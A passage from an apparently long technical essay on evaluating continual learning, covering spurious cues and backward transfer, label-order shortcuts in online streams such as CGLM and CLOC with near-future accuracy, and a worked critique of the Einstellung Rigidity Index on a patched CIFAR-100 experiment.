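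Lesort shows the gaps in charts and describes their size only in words. The linear layer's accuracy dropped considerably when it had to choose among all classes. The weight-normalised layer did about as badly, while the nearest-mean classifier's drop was significantly smaller. For the three datasets other than CIFAR-10, the results are averages over four pretrained networks. Lesort concludes that the classifier had selected local spurious features, which predict the label within one task but not across the sequence.

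### Whether the controls suffice

The experiment does show that accuracy on old tasks can fall sharply without any forgetting. The explanation in terms of features is less secure, because a linear layer trained one task at a time has another weakness that neither control removes. Its training depends only on the differences between scores within a task. Adding the same quantity to the scores for car and bike changes nothing during January's training:

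$$\frac{e^{o_{\text{car}}+s(z)}}{e^{o_{\text{car}}+s(z)}+e^{o_{\text{bike}}+s(z)}}=\frac{e^{o_{\text{car}}}}{e^{o_{\text{car}}}+e^{o_{\text{bike}}}}$$

But s(z) can determine whether "car" scores higher than "bus" in February, and it can vary from picture to picture. Weight normalisation removes differences in length and in the constants, but the car and bike weights can still share a direction that January's training never tested. The nearest-mean classifier avoids the problem because it measures distance the same way for every class. Its smaller drop could therefore reflect scores that are comparable across classes, as well as better features. A classifier that used only good features, such as a vehicle's shape, could still fail Lesort's test.

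In *On the importance of cross-task features for class-incremental learning*, Soutif-Cormerais, Masana and colleagues (2021) come closer to isolating the features. They used replay to train two kinds of network on CIFAR-100, one that learned to separate all the classes seen so far and one that learned only to separate classes within the same task. They then froze both networks' features and retrained the last layer on a balanced set of stored pictures from all classes, so that the scores could be compared.

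With all old pictures available, the first kind of network reached 66.8 per cent accuracy over ten tasks and the second reached 56.6. Over twenty tasks the gap was about 15 points. So features learned within single tasks generalise less well, but they still supported most of the accuracy. With only 20 stored pictures per class, the networks reached 40.6 and 34.8 per cent over ten tasks. The missing comparisons between tasks explain less than half of the shortfall, and Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues suspect that the rest arose because too little knowledge passed from one task to another.

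They also measured how much of the apparent forgetting comes from the growing number of classes. To compute their cumulative forgetting score, they treat the first k tasks as one problem, restrict the network's choices to the classes in those tasks, and track its accuracy as training continues, so the problem doesn't get harder as new classes are added. With ten tasks and 20 stored pictures per class, ordinary average forgetting was 28.8 points and cumulative forgetting was 0.4.

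The second figure probably understates the damage. By the time a network can be tested on all the classes in the first k tasks, learning task k may already have reduced accuracy on the earlier ones, and the starting accuracy includes that loss. The networks also used replay, so the result does not show that plain fine-tuning causes little forgetting.

Each cause calls for a different remedy, and a few extra tests can help to tell them apart:

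| Likely cause | What to look for | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Later training overwrote knowledge | Accuracy falls even within the old task | Protect old weights, or replay old examples |
| Scores are not comparable across tasks | Accuracy within the task holds, and adjusting the scores restores the rest | Recalibrate the last layer |
| A feature no longer separates the classes | Accuracy within the task holds, but adjusting the scores helps little | Learn from old and new classes together |
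| A cue changed its meaning | Accuracy falls on ordinary tests but not on cue-removed ones | Add examples that break the pattern |

Replay can help in every row, so it is a good default remedy. For the same reason, if replay raises BWT, the engineers still don't know what had gone wrong.

### A coloured square that changes with every task

Unlike the frozen-network experiment, SpuriousCIFAR2 has a cue that Lesort added deliberately. The dataset groups the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two, means of transport (cars, trucks, ships, aeroplanes and horses) and everything else (birds, cats, dogs, deer and frogs). In each of ten tasks, he chose a colour for each of the two classes and put a two-by-two-pixel square of that colour at a random position in the class's training pictures. The colours changed with every task, and the test pictures had no squares.

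When every training picture had a square, a network trained on one task was almost perfect on pictures with squares and close to chance on pictures without them. Over the ten tasks, its average accuracy on pictures without squares stayed below 70 per cent, while a model trained without squares reached 96.73 per cent.

Lesort then put squares on only some of the pictures. Replay worked despite the cue up to a certain level of correlation but failed when the correlation was perfect, probably for much the same reason as in the disjoint version of ConCon, where a growing list of cues classifies every stored and new picture correctly. If a quarter of the pictures have no square, the list can't classify them, so the network has to learn something about animals and vehicles.

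He also tried methods designed to find invariant features, which predict the label in the same way across several environments. He combined these methods with replay to give them several environments to compare, and tuned each method with about a hundred runs. With squares on 75 per cent of the pictures, plain fine-tuning and plain replay still did best, even when each task contained only one of the original five kinds of object for each class, such as cars against deer.

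Two other measures helped in particular cases. Passing the pictures through a pretrained network cancelled out much of the squares' influence, though Lesort notes that this requires a trustworthy network and a cue that is only noise. Every network in the frozen-network experiment was pretrained, and the failures still occurred. Spectral decoupling, which encourages a network to keep learning useful features after an easy one has reduced its error, greatly improved replay when the correlation was perfect. Dropout, which randomly switches off some activations during training, made no difference.

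The squares are so easy to filter out that Lesort advises against using the dataset to rank methods by robustness.

### Protecting the cue along with the task

Methods that prevent forgetting generally treat any increase in error on an old task as harmful. A common definition says that two examples interfere if an update that reduces the error on one increases it on the other:

$$\nabla L_{\text{old}}\cdot\nabla L_{\text{new}}<0$$

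Lesort objects that a network may need this kind of update to stop relying on a cue. If the street classifier stops using colour before it has learned much about shape, it will make more mistakes on January's photographs for a while. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's method blocks updates that increase the error on stored examples, so it could also prevent the classifier from giving up colour.

A single weight illustrates what a penalty such as EWC does. Suppose the classifier gave colour a weight of w* in January, and February's photographs favour a weight of zero. If a is the strength of that pressure and F the importance that EWC assigns to the weight, training minimises

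$$\tfrac{1}{2}a\,w^2+\tfrac{1}{2}F\,(w-w^*)^2,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad w=\frac{F}{a+F}\,w^*$$

If F is three times a, the model keeps three-quarters of its old reliance on colour. Raising F helps the model retain everything it learned in January, including this mistaken reliance.

However, F (the Fisher information) is not always high for a cue. In a simple logistic classifier, F is the average of p(1 − p)x², where x is the feature and p is the predicted probability. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.09 at p = 0.9 but only 0.0099 at p = 0.99. A cue that makes the classifier almost certain can therefore end up with weaker protection than a less reliable cue, unless the engineers increase the penalty to compensate. The measurements by Lee and colleagues still support Lesort's general point, because reliance on an old cue mostly grew as they made EWC and other methods more stable.

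### Forgetting on purpose

Jeon, Lee and colleagues, in *Learning without Prejudices* (2023), distinguish benign forgetting, which removes a bias learned from misleading correlations in the training data, from malignant forgetting, which removes something useful. Their method tries to prevent only the malignant kind. It generates representations of earlier data to preserve useful knowledge. To encourage benign forgetting, it varies the network's internal features during contrastive learning, which trains the network to give related examples similar representations. Jeon and colleagues report that the method works well in several biased settings. *A Comprehensive Survey of Forgetting in Deep Learning Beyond Continual Learning* (2023) also distinguishes harmful from beneficial forgetting, and adds that discarding unnecessary information can free capacity for new knowledge.

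A higher forgetting score is sometimes better. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning through Model Growth* (2025) applies the usual score to the percentage of cases in which a language model prefers a stereotype, so a higher score means a larger fall in bias. An ordinary model became less biased as it learned new tasks, while one built by a growth method meant to reduce forgetting stayed at 60 to 61 per cent. These results are easy to interpret because the test measures only bias. Accuracy on January's photographs, however, combines answers based on paint with answers based on shape, so you can't tell from that number alone which of them the classifier has lost.

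Removing unwanted knowledge deliberately requires a way to find it. *ErrorEraser* (Cao, Wei and colleagues, 2025) does this by looking for unusual examples. It learns how a task's examples are distributed in the network's feature space, selects some from sparsely populated regions, and fine-tunes the network to move its decisions away from them. It needs no data from earlier tasks. Cao and colleagues report higher accuracy and less forgetting with three families of continual learning methods.

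But they tested it on wrong labels, and a cue may require the opposite treatment. If 95 per cent of January's cars are red, the red cars are typical and the white ones unusual. A method that treats unusual examples as errors might erase the photographs that show colour to be unreliable. Capitani and colleagues therefore give such exceptions extra space in the replay buffer. BiasPruner, by Bayasi and colleagues, prunes parts of networks that classify medical images.

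A network may retain a cue that no longer affects its answers. Lu and Ji (2026), in *Association Restoration Test*, examined this in networks trained on a single biased dataset rather than a sequence of tasks. They took four unlearning methods, which are designed to remove specified information from a trained model, and adapted them to suppress cues such as the background in bird photographs. One method raised the lowest accuracy for any group in CelebA from 36.7 to 82.8 per cent.

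To see whether the cue could return, they found the direction in the network's features that separated, for example, waterbirds on land from waterbirds on water. They then strengthened each picture's component along that direction and passed the result to the original last layer:

$$h'=h+\beta\,P_u(h-\mu_c)$$

Here h is the picture's features, μ_c is the average for its class, and P_u(h − μ_c) is the part of the difference along the direction u. Setting β to 2 triples this part. The four adapted methods often lost much of their worst-group accuracy and made more of the errors that the cue predicts, especially with the birds. Networks retrained on balanced data from the start lost little.

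Tripling a component inside the network is an artificial test, and it uses the true label to choose the direction. It shows that the last layer can still respond to the cue, but not that any real photograph would trigger that response. The remaining ability to respond matters more than usual for a continual learner, because later training could strengthen the same connection again. A direct test would be to remove a cue after one task, train on several more, and then measure reliance on the cue again.

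### The case for BWT

BWT is still a useful measure of retained performance. If the classifier starts recording January's bikes as trams, the city's traffic counts are wrong, whether the cause is an overwritten weight or an obsolete feature. The harder question in class-incremental learning is also realistic, since the streets contain all four kinds of vehicle. Someone deciding whether to install an update may need to know only how much worse it is on the old photographs, and they can calculate that with BWT from a table of accuracies, without a list of suspected cues.

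Backward transfer (BWT) needs to be reported with final accuracy. *C-Flat++* (2025) gives an example in which one method's accuracy on a task falls from 80 to 70 per cent and another's falls from 90 to 75 per cent. The second method has the worse BWT but is still more accurate.

BWT is a net score, so it can also hide gains and losses that cancel out. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) separately counts answers that change from right to wrong and from wrong to right, and subtracts the changes expected from guessing. If 12 of the street classifier's 100 answers become wrong and 10 others become right, BWT is only −2. Those 22 photographs are also worth checking for a cue. If most of the 12 show white cars and most of the 10 show red ones, the classifier has probably begun to rely more on paint.

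Accuracy on an earlier task can overstate or understate what a learner has retained. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) points out that a learner can perform well with outdated beliefs, or lose relevant knowledge without an immediate drop in performance. Conversely, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found that a language model's recall of old facts could collapse and then partly return while it trained only on new ones, so the model had kept at least some of the old facts.

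## Cues in the order of the data stream

A cue can lie in the order in which pictures arrive, as well as in visible features such as paint, backgrounds and coloured squares. If a street camera photographs the same queue of buses for ten minutes, a classifier can do well by repeating the previous label, without using anything in the new photograph.

Such cues matter most in online continual learning, where data arrive in a stream of small batches and each batch serves first as a test and then as training data. The model predicts the labels, receives the correct ones, trains on the batch and moves on to the next. Online accuracy is the share of these predictions that are right:

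$$A_{\text{online}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{1}\left[f_{\theta_t}(x_{t+1})=y_{t+1}\right]$$

Here θ_t denotes the weights after training on the first t examples, and the bracket is 1 if the prediction for the next example is correct and 0 if not. Researchers use the score to measure how quickly a model adapts to change, but a classifier can score well by always repeating the previous label. If ten photographs show three cars in a row, then three bikes, then four buses, this classifier gets seven of the last nine right.

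### A classifier that never sees the pictures

Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning*, measured this repetition in two streams of photographs ordered by time. CGLM contains about 460,000 pictures of landmarks in 10,788 classes. CLOC contains 39 million pictures from Flickr, and the task is to identify which of 713 places each one comes from.

The blind classifier ignores the picture and predicts the most common label among the last k examples. On CGLM it did best with k = 1 and reached 50 per cent accuracy, compared with 0.01 per cent for random guessing. On CLOC it did best with k = 10 and reached 17 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for random guessing.

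When k is 1, the blind classifier is right exactly when a picture has the same label as the one before it. Its accuracy of about half on CGLM therefore means that about half the pictures show the same landmark as the previous picture, probably because people upload several photographs of a visit together.

### Overfitting to the latest pictures

A neural network could pick up the same pattern by overfitting to the examples it saw last. To test how well such overfitting could perform, Hammoud and colleagues built OverAdapt, which trains only on the most recent examples. It updates only the last layer of a pretrained network, once per incoming batch. They compared it with variants that retrained the whole network or drew their training examples uniformly from everything seen so far, which is replay with unlimited storage.

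They also tested each final model on held-out pictures from the whole stream. They call the accuracy on these pictures backward transfer, although Lopez-Paz and Ranzato defined that term in 2017 as a difference between accuracies. Each cell in the table gives the result on CGLM and then on CLOC.

| Training examples | Layers trained | Online accuracy | Accuracy on past data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most recent (OverAdapt) | Last only | 82 / 27 | 5 / 1 |
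| Most recent | All | 78 / 24 | 7 / 1 |
| Uniform sample | All | 34 / 14 | 42 / 18 |

By online accuracy, OverAdapt looks like an excellent learner. It beat the best existing method on CGLM by more than 30 points, yet by the end of the stream it could recognise hardly any of the landmarks it had seen. The choice of examples accounts for most of this, since training all the layers on recent pictures gave similar results. (The small difference between the first two rows is hard to interpret, because OverAdapt also started from a network pretrained on far more pictures.)

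OverAdapt's 82 per cent is well above the blind classifier's 50, so OverAdapt must also have used the pictures. One likely reason for its high score is that a last layer trained only on recent examples in effect chooses among the few landmarks that appeared recently, which is much easier than choosing among all 10,788.

### Why subtracting a baseline is not enough

Researchers who study data streams had encountered the same problem earlier. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) compares a classifier that detects changes and updates itself with a "No-Change" rule that repeats the last label. On a widely used electricity dataset, the rule scored 85.33 per cent and the classifier 81.23 per cent. Processing can also introduce such order by accident. On another dataset, the No-Change rule scored 43 per cent on the original version, as expected if neighbouring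 labels were independent, and 75 per cent on a version distributed with a popular software package.

One remedy, proposed in 2013, is the Kappa-Temporal score, which rescales accuracy so that the No-Change rule scores zero:

$$\kappa=\frac{A-A_{\text{no change}}}{1-A_{\text{no change}}}$$

The electricity classifier scores (0.8123 − 0.8533)/(1 − 0.8533), or −0.28, which makes the failure obvious. But the formula rescales the accuracy of every method tested on a stream in the same way, so it can't change their order. On CGLM, where the No-Change rule scores 50 per cent, OverAdapt would still beat the uniformly trained network, by +0.64 to −0.32.

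### Near-future accuracy

Hammoud and colleagues instead test the model on an example further ahead in the stream. Their near-future accuracy averages

$$a_t=\mathbb{1}\left[f_{\theta_t}(x_{t+1+S})=y_{t+1+S}\right]$$

where S is the number of examples skipped. With S = 0 this is online accuracy. To choose S, they ran the blind classifier at increasing shifts and took the smallest at which it did about as badly as random guessing. This was 256 pictures for CGLM and 16,384 for CLOC.

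These distances are longer than simple repetition would produce. If each CGLM picture copied the previous label with a probability of one half and otherwise showed a random landmark, the chance that a label had survived S + 1 steps would be

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{S+1}$$

which falls to one in 10,000 after about 13 steps. The measured 256 is partly due to the choice of shifts to test, but it also suggests that people return to the same landmark over a longer stretch of uploads, or that several people upload pictures of it in the same period.

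On CGLM, the two methods trained on recent examples lost about 70 points after the shift, falling to near 10 per cent. The uniformly trained networks scored about the same as before, and now beat the others by a wide margin. For CLOC, the paper reports a drop of 20 to 40 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with its other figures. The drop can't be in percentage points, because the two methods started at 27 and 24 per cent. A relative drop of that size would leave them at 14 per cent or more, level with the uniformly trained network or ahead of it. But the paper reports that they fell well behind it, so they probably lost at least half their accuracy.

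The ranking of published methods changed too. CosineFC was the most accurate when each method could make several updates per batch, with 38 per cent on CGLM and 16 per cent on CLOC. It also scored 77 per cent on past CGLM data. CosineFC was designed for ordinary continual learning without a stream, and it compares the direction of a picture's features with that of each class's weights. With one update per batch, ACM was the best method on CGLM, at 29 per cent. ACM trains no network. It stores the features of every picture and gives a new picture the label of its nearest neighbours. OverAdapt's own design came second with 21 per cent once it sampled uniformly. On CLOC, plain replay and CosineFC led with about 13 per cent.

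Hammoud and colleagues conclude that retention and adaptation are closely linked, because a model that remembers what the Eiffel Tower looks like will recognise it in new weather.

### What the shift removes

Over a long stream, online and near-future accuracy are averaged over almost the same pictures. Both include the picture at position 1,000, for example, but near-future accuracy tests it with a model that stopped learning S examples earlier. A drop from online to near-future accuracy therefore measures how much the last S examples helped the model, through both the label cue and any genuinely new information they contained.

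How much genuinely new information the shift discards depends on how fast the world changes. The shifts are only 0.06 per cent of the CGLM stream and 0.04 per cent of the CLOC stream, so gradual changes such as new buildings or better cameras should barely matter. Sudden changes might matter more. If a city replaces its buses overnight, a classifier could learn the new design within 200 photographs, but a test with S = 256 would not measure how quickly it adapted.

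The steady score of the uniformly trained networks doesn't show whether the last few hundred pictures contained a cue or real information. These networks give those pictures hardly any weight, so using versions from a few hundred pictures earlier barely lowers their score in either case.

A better indication comes from the appendix to *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning*, which also tests networks trained on half recent and half uniformly sampled examples. On CLOC, this mixture had the highest near-future accuracy by a significant margin. The blind classifier is at chance at that distance, so copying recent labels can't explain the advantage, and the mixed networks had probably adapted to real changes. But they were only half as accurate on past data as the uniformly trained network, so some adaptation on CLOC did come at the expense of retention, which qualifies the paper's main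 conclusion. On CGLM, recent examples brought no such benefit in near-future accuracy.

The criterion for choosing S also rules out one form of adaptation, learning that a class has become more common, because it treats this as a spurious correlation. If a tram strike filled the streets with bikes for a month, a blind classifier that predicts "bike" would do well throughout, so S would have to exceed a month's photographs before its accuracy fell to chance. More generally, *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series; The Case for Continuous Adaptation* (2018) gives a short proof that any stream whose underlying distribution drifts also has dependence over time, because the most recent examples indicate which distribution currently applies. A shift long enough to remove all such dependence would therefore also remove whatever the model could adapt to.

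### What a blind classifier cannot detect

S may instead be too small, because a blind classifier detects only patterns in the labels. According to the appendix, correlations among the pictures are harder to isolate.

An experiment by Bornschein, Li and Rannen-Triki (2024), in *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning*, suggests how large these other correlations are. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on CLOC. It could consult several hundred recent pictures and their labels before predicting where the next one came from. They then removed one source of information at a time:

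| Information available for the prediction | Online accuracy on CLOC |
|---|---|
| Recent labels only | 18 |
| Current picture only | 19 |
| Current picture and recent labelled pictures, standard image features | 59 |
| Current picture and recent labelled pictures, stronger image features | 70 |

Recent labels alone give about the same accuracy as the blind classifier. Combining them with the pictures gives far higher accuracy than either source alone. This is probably because many people upload to Flickr at once, so the last few labels mostly belong to other people's pictures, and the network needs the current picture to find the related ones. If it has the same tiled wall as a picture from 50 uploads ago, the network can copy that picture's label without having learned anything about Lisbon.

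A more sensitive control would be a classifier that finds the most similar recent picture and copies its label. Researchers could increase S until this classifier did no better than one that searched an equally large set of much older pictures. At a shift of 16,384, the transformer would use only pictures at least that far behind the test picture, so researchers could also measure how much of the 59 to 70 per cent depends on close neighbours.

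CLOC's original 2021 protocol included a different precaution. Prabhu, Cai and colleagues (2023) explain in *Online Continual Learning Without the Storage Constraint* that it tested each model on pictures in the next batch that came from a different user. This removes most of the correlated pictures without requiring an older model for the test. Bornschein and colleagues note that recent work has used the unfiltered stream instead, so part of the problem arose when researchers dropped this safeguard. However, the filter requires user names, and it would not help if many strangers photographed the same event. Hammoud and colleagues preferred not to remove correlated pictures because doing so would make the stream less natural.

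### When recent labels are good evidence

Whether the order of a stream is a cue depends on the intended use, as with the water behind the waterbirds. Suppose a blurred photograph fits a tram twice as well as a bus, but nine out of ten recent vehicles at that stop were buses. If the recent labels matter only through how common each vehicle is, the odds are

$$\frac{P(\text{bus})}{P(\text{tram})}=\underbrace{\frac{1}{2}}_{\text{picture}}\times\underbrace{\frac{9}{1}}_{\text{recent labels}}=4.5$$

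"Bus" is the better answer, and a classifier that ignored the queue would be throwing away information.

In some applications this kind of information is most of what there is to learn. When examples depend on earlier ones, *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) calls building that dependence into the model a logical strategy. *Don't Look Back in Anger* (2026) and *MAcPNN* (2026) go further and choose streams for this property. Both use hourly pollution readings from Seoul and weather records from Idaho, and in *MAcPNN* the correct label depends on up to ten earlier values. Pollution at noon really does depend on pollution at eleven, so skipping ahead until the dependence disappeared would defeat the purpose of these benchmarks.

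Bornschein and colleagues defend next-step prediction on more general grounds. They argue that using a test set assumes the order of the data doesn't matter. For an epidemic, randomly chosen weeks would make a poor test, because filling in a gap between known weeks is easier than predicting the next one. They prefer to add up the model's loss on each new example, which equals the number of bits needed to encode all the labels with the model's help. But a model can lower this total by exploiting any regularity in the stream, including holiday uploads, so the total is a fair measure of success only if the deployed model will meet the same regularities.

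For the street cameras, the right measure depends on when the correct labels arrive. If staff label every photograph within seconds, the classifier can legitimately use the queue of buses, and online accuracy is the right measure. If they label the day's photographs the next morning, the classifier never has labels for the last few hours. Its accuracy in service is then near-future accuracy, with S equal to the number of photographs still waiting for labels. Engineers can therefore choose S without a blind classifier. If they don't know the delay, they can report accuracy at several shifts, from zero upwards, with the blind classifier's score at each.

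Measuring near-future accuracy requires keeping an old copy of the model until the later examples arrive, and Hammoud and colleagues recommend running the test periodically instead of on every example. They also point out that a fixed S is a simplification, because the correlations may grow or shrink during the stream. They do not claim that their score definitively measures adaptation.

### Use since 2023

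Later papers mention the problem more often than they use near-future accuracy. The survey *Recent Advances of Foundation Language Models-based Continual Learning* (2024) lists it among the metrics for online learning and gives its formula. *Diagnosing Shortcut-Induced Rigidity in Continual Learning* (2025) cites Hammoud and colleagues as evidence that spurious label correlations can distort online metrics.

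Prabhu and colleagues, who introduced ACM and two of whom also co-wrote the critique, added the new measure in an appendix to a revised version of their paper. ACM stayed 5 to 10 points ahead of other methods that use a fixed network. They take this as further evidence that ACM had not exploited label correlations. This is weak evidence, because a method can lose many points to the shift and still come first. Their main results still use online accuracy.

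*DuoCL* (Arockiaraj, Parikh and colleagues, 2026) still scores its method by average online accuracy in the streaming experiments, including one on CLOC. It neither reports near-future accuracy nor cites the paper that proposed it. The method adds every batch to a set of running statistics, rebuilds the classifier from these at intervals, and periodically trains the network beneath the classifier. To test the effect of training the network, *DuoCL* compares the method with a version whose network stayed fixed, and on CLOC the full method did better every month. The running statistics give old and new examples equal weight, which should limit overfitting to the latest labels, but the network trains only on recent pictures. The gain could therefore come from adapting to new kinds of picture or from remembering the latest uploads. Scoring the same two models with a shift of 16,384 would help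 to tell which.

*Beyond Update Counts*, a protocol from October 2026, addresses the timing problem in models that keep updating while in use. It recommends reporting exactly which updates a model had completed before each scored answer. It also recommends separate results for whether the model acquired the new information, whether it retained that information after later updates, and whether unrelated answers stayed the same. Separate scores for OverAdapt would have put the 82 per cent and the 5 per cent side by side.

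## The Einstellung Rigidity Index

The Einstellung Rigidity Index (ERI) also compares several scores, to show whether a model that has learned earlier tasks relies more on a cue in a new task than a model that starts from scratch. In psychology, the Einstellung effect is the tendency of a familiar solution to keep people from finding a better one. *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* (Sheridan and Reingold, 2013) describes a classic experiment in which people practised one way of measuring water with jugs. Many of them then said that a similar-looking problem could not be solved, although people without the practice solved it easily.

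Gu and Shi, who proposed the index in October 2025, suspect that neural networks can suffer from something similar. Weights inherited from earlier tasks may steer a network towards whichever features most easily predicted the earlier labels. This "shortcut-induced rigidity", as they call it, would make it harder for a network to acquire new skills, unlike catastrophic forgetting, which erodes old ones.

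### Three comparisons with a fresh start

The index compares a continual learner with a baseline trained from scratch on the new task alone. Both learn the new task with the cue present. The experimenters then test both models with the cue visible and again with it masked.

Adaptation Delay (AD) compares how soon the two models reach a chosen accuracy τ on pictures with the cue:

$$\text{AD}=E_{\text{CL}}(\tau)-E_{\text{S}}(\tau)$$

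E is the number of epochs, or passes through the new data, that a model needs. CL stands for the continual learner and S for the from-scratch baseline. A negative AD means that the continual learner needed fewer epochs than the baseline.

Performance Deficit (PD) is the gap in final accuracy, again with the cue visible:

$$\text{PD}=A_{\text{S}}^{\text{cue}}-A_{\text{CL}}^{\text{cue}}$$

A positive PD means the continual learner ended up less accurate than an independent model. Forward transfer, as Pan and colleagues define it, is the same comparison with the sign reversed.

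The third part, relative Suboptimal Feature Reliance, uses the accuracy that each model loses when the cue disappears:

$$\Delta=A^{\text{cue}}-A^{\text{mask}},\qquad \text{SFR}_{\text{rel}}=\Delta_{\text{CL}}-\Delta_{\text{S}}$$

If SFR_rel is positive, masking costs the continual learner more than it costs the baseline.

The warning pattern is an AD well below zero, a PD of zero or less, and a positive SFR_rel. Suppose that all of February's cars are red and all its bikes white. A street classifier trained on January's data and then February's reaches 80 per cent accuracy on February's after 3 epochs and ends at 95. One trained only on February's data needs 10 epochs to reach 80 per cent and ends at 93. With the paint masked, the first scores 60 and the second 85. AD is −7 epochs, PD is −2 points and SFR_rel is 35 − 8, or +27 points. January's training seemed to help on the ordinary tests,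 but it left the classifier far more dependent on paint.

Gu and Shi also describe a "benign-avoidance" pattern, in which AD is negative, PD positive and SFR_rel negative. In this pattern, the continual learner adapts quickly without relying on the cue, so its accuracy is slightly lower when the cue is visible.

A negative SFR_rel can arise in two ways, however. The continual learner may benefit less from a helpful cue, or the cue may actively harm it. Gu and Shi therefore interpret the score according to the sign of each model's Δ, and they add a variant based on magnitudes for cues that lower accuracy. The simplest comparison of this kind is

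$$|\Delta_{\text{CL}}|-|\Delta_{\text{S}}|$$

which is positive if the cue changes the continual learner's accuracy more than the baseline's, in whichever direction.

### The magenta patch

Gu and Shi tested the index on CIFAR-100, which groups its classes into 20 superclasses. A ResNet-18 first learned eight superclasses, then four more in a second phase of up to 50 epochs. Images from two of those four had a magenta patch in a fixed position. For the masked test, Gu and Shi covered the patch with a black square.

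They compared five continual learning procedures with the from-scratch baseline, using four random seeds. The procedures were fine-tuning, an online version of EWC, DER++, gradient projection memory (GPM), and deep generative replay (DGR). GPM avoids updates in directions that mattered to earlier tasks. DGR trains a second network to imitate earlier pictures and replays the imitations.

The next table gives the mean accuracies and the scores calculated from them. The last column shows accuracy on the two superclasses that never had a patch.

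| Method | Patch visible | Patch masked | Δ | PD | SFR_rel | Unpatched superclasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 0.628 | 0.608 | +0.020 | n/a | n/a | 0.706 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.600 | 0.695 | −0.095 | 0.028 | −0.115 | 0.793 |
| EWC | 0.606 | 0.691 | −0.085 | 0.022 | −0.105 | 0.804 |
| DER++ | 0.601 | 0.676 | −0.075 | 0.027 | −0.095 | 0.796 |
| GPM | 0.602 | 0.694 | −0.092 | 0.026 | −0.112 | 0.792 |
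| DGR | 0.381 | 0.502 | −0.121 | 0.247 | −0.141 | 0.730 |

For DER++, the calculation is

$$\text{PD}=0.628-0.601=0.027$$

$$\text{SFR}_{\text{rel}}=(0.601-0.676)-(0.628-0.608)=-0.075-0.020=-0.095$$

No method showed the warning pattern. All five had a positive deficit and a negative SFR_rel, and all except DGR reached moderate accuracy sooner than the baseline. Masking the patch lowered the baseline's accuracy by 2 points but raised that of every continual learner, so Gu and Shi conclude that the patch acted as a distractor for them. The magnitude variant gives +0.055 (0.075 − 0.020) for DER++ because the patch affected its accuracy more than the baseline's, even though the patch lowered its accuracy.

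### The transfer that the ordinary score concealed

With the patch masked, DER++ scored 6.8 points higher than a network that had never seen the first eight superclasses. On the patched pictures it scored 2.7 points lower, and an engineer who saw only that result would conclude that the earlier training had been slightly harmful.

That second gap is the nearest thing in the experiment to a measure of genuine transfer, although it isn't one of the three parts of the index. It can be recovered from two of them:

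$$A_{\text{CL}}^{\text{mask}}-A_{\text{S}}^{\text{mask}}=-(\text{PD}+\text{SFR}_{\text{rel}})$$

For DER++ this gives −(0.027 − 0.095), or 0.068. The unpatched superclasses provide a check, because testing on them requires no mask:

| Advantage over the from-scratch baseline, in points | Patched superclasses, patch masked | Unpatched superclasses |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | +8.7 | +8.7 |
| EWC | +8.3 | +9.8 |
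| DER++ | +6.8 | +9.0 |
| GPM | +8.6 | +8.6 |
| DGR | −10.6 | +2.4 |

For four of the five methods, the two estimates agree closely even though they come from different photographs, so the mask probably did not create the whole advantage. The check is slightly flawed because, in the second phase, the absence of a patch was also a cue that a picture belonged to one of the other two superclasses, although the baseline could use that cue too.

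Fine-tuning gained about as much as the methods that protect old knowledge, so most of the benefit seems to come from having trained on the first eight superclasses, and little from protecting what was learned.

DGR is the exception. Gu and Shi suspect that its generated memories were too general and kept the network from learning features specific to the new superclasses. That could explain a low score overall, but it doesn't explain why DGR was 10.6 points behind on one pair of superclasses and 2.4 points ahead on the other.

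### How firm the figures are

Gu and Shi's commentary conflicts with their table in places. At one point they describe the deficit as negative and SFR_rel as slightly positive, but the table shows positive deficits and negative values of SFR_rel. They also write that masking improved accuracy for every model, but in the table a baseline lost accuracy under the mask. The table is the better guide because the published accuracies reproduce its scores exactly and the abstract reports the same signs.

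Most of the deficits are too small to distinguish reliably from zero. EWC's is 0.022 with a standard deviation of 0.046 across only four seeds, which gives a conventional 95 per cent interval of about −0.05 to +0.10. By the same rough calculation, only the deficits of DER++ and DGR clearly differ from zero. For the other three methods, even the sign of PD is uncertain, and that sign is part of what distinguishes the benign pattern from the warning.

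All five values of SFR_rel are clearly negative, but they aren't independent, because each subtracts the same baseline. That baseline's masked accuracy was 0.608, with a standard deviation of 0.033. If its true value were one standard deviation higher, at 0.641, SFR_rel for DER++ would shrink from −0.095 to −0.062, and DER++'s advantage in masked accuracy would fall from 6.8 points to 3.5. The direction of the result would not change, but its size depends heavily on four runs of one network.

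Another puzzling result is the accuracy on the first eight superclasses, which Gu and Shi report as evidence of good retention. Fine-tuning should have fallen well behind, but its accuracy is 0.684, and the other four methods range from 0.678 to 0.691. Perhaps the two phases interfered very little with each other, for instance because they had separate output layers. Or the accuracies may have been recorded at the end of the first phase, in which case they don't measure retention.

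### A black square is also an input

The masked test should show how a model performs without the cue, but the network may also react to the black square itself. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, studied this by blacking out small squares of ImageNet photographs. As they covered more squares, a ResNet-50 increasingly predicted "maze", "crossword puzzle" or "carton", whatever the photograph showed. Its predictions changed quickly even when the experimenters covered the least relevant areas first. Once they had covered a quarter of the picture, the predictions were largely unrelated to the original object.

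Masking one small square changes a picture much less than covering a quarter of it. This bias also normally lowers accuracy, so it can't easily explain why masking helped the continual learners. But it could explain the baseline's 2-point drop in accuracy, which Gu and Shi interpret as mild reliance on the patch.

The black square may also preserve part of the cue, because it is a single-colour block in the same place as the magenta patch. A network that had learned "a flat square here means one of these two superclasses" might treat black and magenta alike. Masking would then barely change its accuracy, and the index would not detect its reliance on the square. The small change in the baseline is also consistent with this.

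The improvement in the continual learners is stranger than it first appears, because they had trained on magenta patches in the second phase. Their accuracy on the patched superclasses is the product of two shares:

$$A=\Pr(\text{answer is in the patched pair})\times\Pr(\text{right one of the two}\mid\text{answer is in the pair})$$

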